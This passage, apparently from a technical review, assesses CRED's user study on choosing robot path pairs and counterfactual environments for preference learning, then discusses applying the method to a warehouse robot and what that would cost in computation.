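| Random paths and environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Average estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except for its accuracy on the table task when compared with random paths and environments. So better-chosen pairs can improve learning and reduce workload without changing the question. But the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from changing the environment. The random paths didn't have to reach the goal, which may be why people found them harder to judge. Each of CRED's paths was also the best for some set of weights, so they probably looked more sensible.

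The study also provides little evidence about undesirable pairs. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the robot off asphalt roads, so nobody had to compromise on their own rules. *CRED* doesn't report how often both paths went against these preferences, and the software doesn't check for this when it selects a pair.

For the warehouse, the most promising use would be to separate rules that the robot always breaks together. If a corridor is both an area to avoid and a one-way road, the software could show it without the one-way rule and ask whether the shortcut is now worth taking. This would create a pair of paths that differ in only one rule, which the real map doesn't have.

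Moving rules around the building would be riskier. Asphalt is much the same on any street, but a warehouse user may want the robot to avoid an area because of the people who work there, so the rule's weight may not apply elsewhere. Users would also have to remember that the map on the screen is hypothetical.

Generating the pairs takes a lot of computation because the software must plan many paths for every version of the environment. The earlier paper on the method, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), notes that training a robot separately for each set of weights can be slow. A warehouse planner can skip that training because it calculates paths directly from the map. It could also discard any imaginary map where neither path is likely to be acceptable, but the CRED experiments didn't include such a check.
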